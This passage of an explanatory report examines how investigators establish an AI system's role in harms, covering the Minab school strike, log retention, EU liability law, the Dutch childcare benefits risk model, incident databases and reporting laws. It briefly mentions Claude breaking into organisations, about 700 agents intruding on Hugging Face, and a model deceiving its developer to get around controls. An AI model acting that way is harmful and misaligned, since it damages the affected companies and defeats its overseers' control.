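Even a commercial model can run where its provider can't see it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and one strike hit a school in the town of Minab. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The American military was choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, 2026).

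If Amodei did not know, Anthropic probably had no log from which he could find out. The military or Palantir would have the records that might answer the question. Those records would have to show whether software had proposed the school as a target, what information it had used, and what the officer who approved the strike had seen.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If an old database still listed the building as a military site, the decisive error may have come before any model was involved, and a human analyst using the same database could have made it too. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The evidence so far supports the claim that the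 military used an AI system in the campaign, but it doesn't establish whether Claude contributed to the choice of the school.

The most common limit on these searches is that the records have been deleted. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organisations to ask whether their logs could reconstruct an incident and would still exist when someone needed them. Logs often fail this test when harm emerges slowly. The woman in Edmonton had spent well over a year asking why her benefit had stopped, and a 30-day log would have been deleted before she had much reason to ask. The EU's AI Act will require companies and agencies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months once its postponed rules for those systems apply, but that minimum would also have been too short in her case.

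### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it riskier for companies to withhold records. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. Under the new directive, an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but the defect and the causal link become easier to prove.

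Suppose an app that uses AI to calculate insulin doses tells a patient to take too much, and the patient ends up in hospital. If the patient sues and presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the app's logs and test results. The order must be proportionate and must protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the app was defective.

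The court must also presume a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, as a fault in dose calculation typically causes an overdose.

If a system's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that the patient had entered the wrong weight.

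The directive may not help much when the log no longer exists. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days under its normal policy has arguably not failed to disclose anything, and the patient would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. National courts will have to decide how to treat these cases. If they are lenient, companies will have a reason to keep fewer logs, though a company that keeps none also loses evidence that might clear it.

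The directive also leaves out most of the harms that are hardest to see. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed personal data. It doesn't cover the financial loss of a person who lost a benefit or a loan because of a risk score. Only individuals can claim, so the companies that Claude broke into could not use it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A patient who doesn't know that software calculated the dose has no reason to ask a court for the software's logs.

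### The privacy case against long retention

Keeping conversations longer would help investigators, but it would risk the privacy of a very large number of people who have nothing to do with any harm. People discuss their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles with chatbots. A stored conversation can leak, a hacker can steal it, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

Staff or contractors can also read stored conversations. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Anthropic says that by default its employees can't read the conversations it keeps under the June policy, and that each time reviewers open one, they leave a record they can't alter. Such controls reduce the risk from curious employees but don't protect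 conversations from a court order.

In May 2025, the court in the copyright dispute ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete, so that a few publishers could look for copies of their articles. Millions of people lost control over their own chats under this blanket retention order, which lasted until September.

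Privacy is a strong objection to keeping everybody's conversations for years, but a much weaker one to keeping a particular account's records once somebody has reported a serious harm. American law already lets police require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 on request, while they seek a warrant. This law probably covers chatbot providers. A private victim has no such power, but a company that receives a credible warning of a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant evidence. Companies keep most API logs for no more than 30 days, so an investigator should send that warning before arguing about access.

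## Measuring how much of the harm the system caused

An investigator can use a log to prove that an AI system took part in a case, but has to apply a counterfactual test to establish that the case would have ended differently without the system.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to one person without the system, so investigators usually estimate it for a group. If N people went through the system, the net number it harmed is

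harm caused = N × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the share of them who suffered the harm and p₀ is the share of the same people who would have suffered it anyway. Records often supply N and p₁. The investigator has to estimate p₀ from similar people who did not go through the system.

The value of p₀ also depends on what would have replaced the system. Without a risk-scoring model, a benefits office might check nobody, check people at random or use a simple rule. The test can also fail when causes overlap. If a model and a rule would both have picked the same claim, removing only one changes nothing, so an investigator who removes them one at a time, rather than together, will wrongly clear both.

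The test is harder to apply when a system only selects cases for an official to review than when it decides them, as MiDAS often did in Michigan. The investigator has to ask whether the official would have opened the file without the model, and whether the official then treated the person differently because of the model. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal raises both questions.

### The childcare benefits scandal

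Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as monthly advances, based on the income and childcare hours they expect. The benefits office, Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, settles the final amount after the year ends. Until late 2019 its staff applied the law very strictly. According to the finance ministry's 2022 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, they could stop a benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

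Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how Dutch officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large sums at once. Some families lost their jobs or homes, and the government fell over the scandal in 2021.

### How the model chose applications

The office used its risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019. The fullest official description is in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Each month, before payment, the model assigned a score from 0 to 1 to every pending application for rent or childcare benefit, including changes to existing claims. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

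The office sent the highest-scoring applications to a team of officials, who decided what each applicant should receive. The number it sent depended on how many officials were available that month, so an application with a given score could reach them in one month but not in another.

The ministry wrote that these officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. However, PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a review that the office commissioned, reports that officials could not see the score but knew that the applications they received had scored high. Several employees told PwC that officials might therefore have searched the evidence especially carefully for a problem. If so, the model influenced the decisions as well as the selection, even though a person made each decision.

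### What happened to the selected applications

The official figures are in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the office published in January 2024. They cover 2014 to 2019 and leave out 2013 because the data for that year were incomplete.

| | Rent benefit | Childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications selected | 66,828 | 26,054 |
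| Benefit stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Benefit reduced | 29% | 24% |
| Benefit unchanged | 26% | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 6% | 7% |

In all, the model selected 92,882 applications, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in about two-thirds of them. PwC counts these cuts as overpayments caught early, sparing people a larger repayment later. That is also a counterfactual claim, and it holds only where the cut was correct.

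Many of the cuts may not have corrected actual mistakes. Officials wrote to 66,239 of the applicants asking for evidence, and 43% of them sent none, so the cuts often followed an unanswered letter rather than a proven mistake. The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a benefit over a missing or incomplete reply. They stopped benefits in 36,250 cases, and in 24,828 of those they had sent a first letter but no reminder. Some of these applicants had replied in full, so not all of these stops broke the rule.

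The office also used the results of these checks as new training examples. If officials recorded an application as incorrect because the applicant had not answered a letter, the model could learn to pick people who struggle with official letters. The high rate of cuts is therefore poor evidence that the model was good at finding errors.

### The model's share of the recognised victims

The office counted 80,009 people whose applications were selected. That figure adds the totals for the two benefits, so people selected for both are counted twice. In an earlier analysis, the ministry found about 79,000 different people. Using the same method as for its own total, the office found that the government had also recognised 5,439 of these people as victims of the childcare scandal.

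The government had recognised just over 33,100 victims by 31 December 2023, according to *Samenvatting 16e voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie (VGR)* (2024), the parents' association BOinK's summary of the official progress report. The model had selected 5,439 of them, about 16%, at some point between 2014 and 2019. However, it had selected 988 of these people for a check of their rent benefit, which would not normally explain a wrongful childcare debt. Without them, the share is about 13%.

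This share counts recognised victims whom the model selected, whether or not the selection caused the harm. It includes parents who would have become victims without the model, perhaps because another check would have caught the same missing document. It also leaves out anyone the model harmed in 2013 or whose score reached investigators by another route. Still, at least five in six recognised victims do not appear among the people selected in those six years, so the model's monthly selections can't have been the main way parents became victims.

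The overlap between the people the model selected and the recognised victims reveals little about the model's effect, because it doesn't show how many would have become victims anyway. The model selected 20,022 people for childcare checks, and 4,451 of them (22%) were recognised victims. Its selections account for about 3,450 victims if 5% of the 20,022 would have become victims anyway, but only about 450 if 20% would have.

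The government was still assessing some parents when the office made this count. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) confirms that the last full assessments are now complete, so the office could match the two lists again and calculate the share more reliably.

### The comparison of December 2024

The office then tried to find out whether officials had treated people more harshly after the model selected them. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, published in December 2024, its staff examined 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half by other checks. These reviewers had not handled the model's cases before, and they recorded what officials had done without judging whether it was right. A professor of social psychology and a professor of statistics supervised the work.

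For childcare, the comparison group came from a rule called "high benefit, high risk", which picked people whose benefit exceeded a set amount. The researchers took 600 files selected by the model and 600 selected by this rule, with the same number from each year, so that changes in official guidelines would affect both groups equally. Each set contained 100 cases from each of six categories: benefit stopped by officials, large cut, small cut, no change, increase, and recognised victims.

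| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected by the high-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officials asked for evidence | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| Officials sent a reminder after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Officials phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| Officials marked the person for manual checks of later changes | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
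| The office put the person on its fraud-signal list within a year | 17 of 600 (3%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| The person was a recognised victim (leaving out the 100 chosen for that reason) | 146 of 500 (29%) | 145 of 500 (29%) |

The researchers found no sign that the group selected by the model was treated more harshly afterwards. The two groups were close on most of these measures, and where they differed, the model's group often did better.

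The study has no usable comparison for rent benefit, which made up 72% of the selected applications. The researchers compared the model's rent cases with those of people whom an official had earlier marked for manual checks. Many of these people had just been through a check, so the office already had their documents. Officials asked for evidence in only 12 of those 600 files, compared with 423 of the 600 from the model. The researchers suggested that the childcare comparison could stand in, because officials had treated the model's rent and childcare cases alike. But that similarity doesn't show how officials handled rent cases that the model had not picked.

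### What the comparison could not test

The researchers chose both childcare groups to contain exactly 100 stopped benefits, so the files can't show whether selection by the model made a stop more likely. To find out, they would have needed the share of all checks that ended in a stop, for both the model and the high-benefit rule. The equal numbers of recognised victims have the same weakness, because both groups had the same artificial mix of outcomes.

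The combined figures also don't show how the groups differed among the parents who lost most, those whose childcare benefit officials had stopped. Officials marked 91 of the 100 such parents in the model's group for future manual checks, compared with 51 of the 100 in the rule's group. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, though the practical harm may have been small because the mark rarely led officials to ask for new evidence. The model group's advantage in reminders also disappears among these parents. Of those who had not replied in full, officials sent a reminder to 6 of 88 in the model's group and 6 of 53 in the rule's group.

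The parents in the comparison group were also under suspicion. The office had labelled them high risk, and the same team handled both kinds of case. PwC found that the high-benefit rule used data prepared for the model, although it did not use the model's scores. In an appendix, the two professors warned that officials might have been needlessly harsh to both groups.

The finding is reasonable evidence that, once officials had opened a childcare file, the model's involvement made little difference to most of the steps they took. It does not measure the model's effect on parents whose files would have stayed closed without it.

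### Harm from being selected

Selection could hurt people even when officials found nothing wrong. New applicants received no money until the check was over, which took one month or sometimes several, and the ministry accepted that this could cause financial trouble. People with an existing claim kept their old payments and only had to wait for any increase, so Amnesty's description of selected parents having their benefits suspended is too broad. Officials left the benefit unchanged in 25,246 of the selected applications. When one of these was a new application, the model had probably delayed money the applicant was due.

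The model's effect on the total number of people harmed is harder to judge. The office checked as many applications as its staff could handle, so without the model it might have checked a similar number of other people. In that case the model mainly changed who went through a harsh process. It could still have increased the number harmed if it picked people who were more likely to miss a letter or lack a document.

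The office might also have gone back to concentrating on quick payment and mostly checking claims after the year ended, as it had done until 2012. Some families would then have kept an overpayment for longer and faced a larger demand later. The model was meant to prevent this, and it may have done so for some people. But the ministry admitted that the early checks themselves often led to large repayment demands, because someone could lose the whole benefit over a small mistake.

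### The effect of nationality

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The office removed this input from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. In April 2022 the ministry published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which found that 21% of those selected for childcare checks had no Dutch nationality, against 4% of all recipients. For rent benefit the figures were 31% and 7%. These shares imply that, for either benefit, the model was about six times as likely to select someone without Dutch nationality as someone with it.

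Those ratios do not isolate the effect of the nationality input. People selected for childcare checks had an average income of €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and only 23% had a partner, compared with 86%. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which partly reflects how long they have lived in the Netherlands, so removing nationality would still have left a proxy for it in the model. The median age of the number was 2 years for people selected for childcare checks and 28 years for all recipients.

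The ministry argued that changing one characteristic of a selected person would probably still have left them in the highest-risk group, because their other characteristics also raised the score. But according to the same analysis, nobody can work out how much any single input contributed. The ministry's argument rests on group averages. For someone just above that month's cut-off, even a small addition for nationality could have put them in the highest-risk group.

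The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights provides a better comparison. It examined everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018, according to the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. For the high-benefit rule, these odds ratios were 5.60 and 3.52.

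The high-benefit rule looked only at the amount of benefit, so much of the imbalance would have arisen without any nationality input. But the model's ratio was about one and a half times the rule's in both years. The ministry says that nationality counted for less and less over this period. If so, other inputs, such as the age of the service number, probably sustained the difference. These figures also make the December study less reassuring, because its comparison group came from a rule that fell much more heavily on people of foreign descent.

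### Scores in fraud investigations

The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the office had not used the model in its investigations of organised fraud, in which it examined groups of parents together. Four months later the ministry corrected this, saying that a screening team had added the model's scores to its assessments of fraud tips and could pass them on to investigators.

PwC then tried to measure the effect. It found scores in 41 of 79 surviving assessments, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of them, the office opened an investigation partly because of the scores. In another case, the scores were given as a reason for an investigation of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit.

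The office also used scores to pick addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. It put forward 107 addresses partly because of a high score, and for 56 of these the score was the only reason. Of the cases in these records, those 56 come closest to passing a counterfactual test for selection, since the office would presumably not have put them forward without the score. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107 addresses, though PwC could not rule out another cause.

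These numbers are small compared with the monthly checks, but they are incomplete. Staff usually granted colleagues' requests for scores, and nobody kept a record. PwC had results from searches of 46 shared mailboxes but did not search individual ones. It also could not establish how many people lost benefits in the three investigations that the scores had helped to start.

### Four readings of the same model

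The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that processing nationality for the model was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office could have used less intrusive means. It later imposed a fine. The ruling did not depend on a counterfactual, because using the information this way was illegal even if the office would have selected all the same people anyway.

Amnesty calls the use of the model racial profiling, but describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not argue that all the harm came from discrimination. This fits the 16% overlap better than many later accounts that blame an algorithm for the whole scandal. Amnesty wants compensation for parents whom the model selected partly because of their nationality. Not having Dutch nationality always raised the score, so this could include every non-Dutch parent the model selected while nationality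 was an input. Nobody can now tell which of them the model would not have selected if they had been Dutch.

The 2024 parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. It found that the office had not corrected for bias and had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. This confusion helps explain how fraud investigators came to receive scores from a tool for catching mistakes. The inquiry's conclusion about groups is well supported, but it does not establish how many people would have kept their benefits without the model.

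In 2021 the ministry admitted that it could not rule out bias, and in 2022 it admitted that it could not rule out disproportionate harm. Both admissions still stand, although the office found no harsher treatment in 2024, because that finding concerns only what officials did after selection. The ministry also accepts that the model should never have been used in this form.

These readings are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. The evidence supports the view that the model influenced whom officials checked, and did so in a discriminatory way, and that the strict rules and the officials' handling of letters turned many of those checks into serious harm. The evidence does not show how many families the model ruined.

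### The comparisons an investigator needs

A random sample is the most useful baseline. If officials check some applications at random alongside the model's picks, an investigator can compare how often applications in each group contain real errors and how often applicants in each group lose their benefits. The Dutch office assessed some random applications over the years to train the model. In 2015 it also began sampling low-scoring applications to see whether it could safely pay them without a check. Officials asked these applicants for nothing and changed no benefits, so the sampling put nobody at risk. The office dropped the project in 2016 because the samples it needed were too large.

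The office could have answered the question that the December study left open by using a control group. It could have left unchecked a random portion of the applications that the model ranked highest. The share of those applicants who later had wrongful debts would be a direct estimate of p₀. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference between 22% and 17% would be nearly three times its standard error, so it would be hard to attribute to chance.

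Every month, the Dutch office knowingly left likely errors alone because it had too few staff to check every risky application. Some may object to an agency doing this, but the office could have drawn lots among applications near the cut-off without reducing the number of checks. Even without a lottery, an investigator could compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, because their scores would have been nearly the same and who was checked would have depended on the number of available officials rather than on anything about the applicants.

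An investigator needs each month's scores and cut-off to make that comparison, and needs the model itself to test the effect of nationality. Lighthouse Reports could change one input at a time in Rotterdam because the city handed over a working model. The Dutch benefits office kept adjusting its model's inputs and their weights, so an investigator would need the version used in the month in question, along with the data it received and the scores it produced.

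The parliamentary inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked, because the model, its inputs and its results were all missing. In January 2025 members of parliament asked for one last attempt to find out how the model had come about and why it used nationality. In DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025), two junior finance ministers replied that they seriously doubted another investigation would find anything new. An agency has to archive the model, inputs and results every time it runs a model, because questions can come long afterwards. In October 2021, when a member of parliament asked the government to publish the Dutch model, the office had not run it for almost two years.

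## Recording the finding: incident databases and reporting laws

If a finding about an AI system's part in a harm stays in a lawyer's file, people investigating later complaints about the same system can't learn from it. Three public databases collect such cases, mostly from news reports, and a few recent laws require companies to report the most serious ones to the authorities.

### How the databases admit a case

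The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Editors had grouped the submissions into 1,460 incidents, up from just over 1,200 the previous October.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. A case needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, some harm or near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. Editors judge the causal role by a counterfactual test. They don't need to know the exact model, and they accept a named system, an admission, a technical description or a credible attribution as evidence of AI involvement. A detector's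 result alone may not be enough for them to state as fact that AI made something, and they must not guess the developer from the style of the output.

In practice, editors apply this test to press reports and lack the records needed to settle it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concede that it may never be possible to establish what would have happened without the AI. An entry therefore records a credible allegation that AI played a causal role, but does not measure that role.

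One database entry concerns fake nude images of girls at a high school in New Jersey, reportedly made with AI. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), students and staff had reportedly seen the images in private chats, but the police had recovered none. Such testimony is good evidence that the images existed, but weaker evidence of how they were made.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that is almost entirely automatic. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor danger. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could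 have. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

The OECD does not verify the news articles its incident monitor draws on, so its evidence of AI involvement is journalists' reporting, as interpreted by a language model. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The third database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, also takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm. The definition includes no test of what the AI contributed.

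### How entries mark doubt

AIID editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a lawsuit or a news report, and state the claim as fact if the company admits it or a court finds it true. If the company settles without admitting anything, the claim remains an allegation. The OECD's methodology has no comparable rule.

Careful wording helps someone reading a single entry, but entries are hard to sort or count by their wording. The AI Hacking Incidents dataset grades the evidence for each attack. Some entries in the AI Incident Database have extra labels that come close to this. One set separates known facts about a failure from potential ones. Another records whether the incident involved an AI system at all, with a note that this is sometimes difficult to judge. According to Paeth and colleagues, fewer than 220 of the more than 750 incidents in the database in 2024 had either set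 of labels. Researchers therefore can't filter the whole database by strength of evidence.

Many entries also don't identify the system involved. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. AIID editor Daniel Atherton told Booth that news reports about scams on Facebook or Instagram name the platform but not the tool that made the fake.

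### Merging reports and counting incidents

The AIID records a later lawsuit or official inquiry under the entry for the original event. A second crash with the same driving software and a similar cause counts as a new event, which editors can link to the first as a "variant".

The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to merge them. But the monitor collects articles for only four days after an event. Later articles are likely to start a new entry, including those about lawsuits and inquiries, which usually come months afterward.

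Duplicates and general articles about a problem can inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries rose nearly tenfold, but there were too few individual cases to show any trend.

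The best combined count comes from Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, who merged all three databases as they stood in early September 2026. They found 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 were in the AIID or the AIAAIC repository and 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor.

Booth reports that by October 2025 the AIID had already passed its 2024 total. The OECD's figures rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Atherton attributes part of the rise in the AIID to closer press attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids this problem by comparing each topic's share of the coverage instead of the totals.

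### The Dutch scandal and Robodebt as entries

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is Incident 101 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). In 2024 its title was "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm". The accusations were of benefits fraud, not tax fraud, and "due to" overstates the algorithm's role, since most recognised victims do not appear in the records of the risk model's selections. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, write more carefully that the accusations were "in part" due to the algorithm.

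Someone writing a title under the 2026 guide could state the Dutch data protection authority's finding on nationality as fact, but would treat the model's contribution to the false accusations as a separate, unproven claim.

Incident 101 also covers tens of thousands of families in one entry, the same number a single car crash would get, so the number of entries does not measure the number of victims. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the incident began or ended, and they describe a tension between recording one scandal and recording each family's harm.

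Robodebt's fixed averaging rule arguably falls outside the definitions of AI used by two incident databases. The AIID's guide defines AI by abilities such as prediction, classification and reasoning, and the OECD's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output. Robodebt does fit the AIAAIC's wider scope. News reports that call it an AI scandal could still get it into the other two databases, especially the OECD's, which uses a language model to select incidents. An investigator looking for earlier cases of income averaging should search for automation as well as AI.

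### Six filters between a harm and a database

A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If each filter lets through half of the harms that reach it, the share that ends up in the database is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.6%

so 10,000 harms would produce about 156 records. Real pass rates are unknown and differ widely between kinds of harm. The rates below are invented to show what such differences do.

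| Filter | What has to happen | Shocking chatbot reply | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | 95% | 30% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 90% | 5% |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 90% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | 80% | 20% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 30% |
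| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90% | 90% |
| All six | | 44% | 0.04% |

Suppose chatbot replies harm 100 people and credit scores harm 10,000. If each harm is a separate case, the database will hold 44 chatbot cases and 4 credit score cases. A reader would conclude that chatbot replies harm eleven times as many people as credit scores, when they harm one-hundredth as many.

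Mengesha and colleagues expect harms to be easiest to record when they are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and when the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. One example is a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that come out through lawsuits have a moderate chance of being recorded, because somebody has to recognise the AI's part and then go public. Slow harms spread over many people are the least likely to be recorded. The researchers imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

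The cases in earlier sections failed at different filters. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, so those harms failed at detection until Anthropic searched its own transcripts. Osamor's constituents knew that their payments had stopped, but if an AI system did pick them out, their cases failed at attribution.

The six filters explain only how true cases get lost, but false attributions can pass through them too, perhaps more easily if they make a good story. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. This is probably right for crashes and wrongful arrests, where the system is usually known, but less reliable for suspected deepfakes, where people may dispute whether AI was involved.

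### What the databases reveal about companies

Companies that build or use a harmful system could supply the details that journalists lack, but they seldom do. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025, with 4,743 attached reports. Since 2023, the database's editors had tried to tag official responses from the developer or deployer. They tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but 97% of those reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many contained reactions from parents, victims or lawmakers, or a comment that a journalist had obtained from the company.

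Only five of the 163 reports were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. (The paper gives the total here as 64, but five out of 163 fits its figure of 97%.) One came from Microsoft after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, and another came from the maker of a security robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre. None of the five explained what the company had learned or would do differently. So for most entries, the account of what the system did comes from outsiders.

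Companies might disclose more where the law requires it. American companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after them. They checked only whether a filing mentioned the same type of risk, which is a lenient test.

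In half of the incidents (950), the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. In 845 it mentioned the risk both before and after, and in 99 only after. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for instance, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention a matching risk in its filings before or after.

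The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. They can't prove this from their data, because they did not observe the costs. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but mostly because companies added general warnings about AI. A warning that chatbots can make errors is not evidence that a particular error occurred. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the comparison except Alphabet.

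### Letting AI classify the cases

As the databases grow, researchers increasingly use AI to sort them. The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to label AIID incidents by cause, severity and type of risk. Two human experts and eight models classified the same ten incidents for the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. At first, four of the models agreed with the experts' joint verdict on the EU risk level less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' joint verdicts on all five sets of labels at least as well as the experts had agreed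 with each other.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they then tested on. Reclassifying a single incident would change the score on some labels by ten percentage points. The experts and the models also read only the reports attached to each incident, so the test measured whether they interpreted those reports the same way and could not detect errors in the reports about the AI's role.

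### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could reveal cases that journalists never hear about. By November 2025, China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
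|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice, December 2027 for the main high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
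| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Under the EU definition set out by Sidhu and colleagues, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. Article 73 reports go to national authorities, and Article 55 reports go to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 covers only systems defined by the high-risk rules, so its date follows from the postponement of those rules.

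California's definition is narrower. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if death or injury results, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state's reporting deadline is 72 hours and the duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

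The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so California's first and third triggers would not cover it. OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as harm from a catastrophic risk or if the agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth trigger describes. A law aimed at catastrophes can therefore fail to cover an attack by about 700 agents on another company.

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them. From 2027, California's emergency office must produce an anonymised annual summary. The summary may show how many incidents developers reported, but it will not help anyone find out whether a particular system has failed before.

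### Reporting starts only after somebody notices

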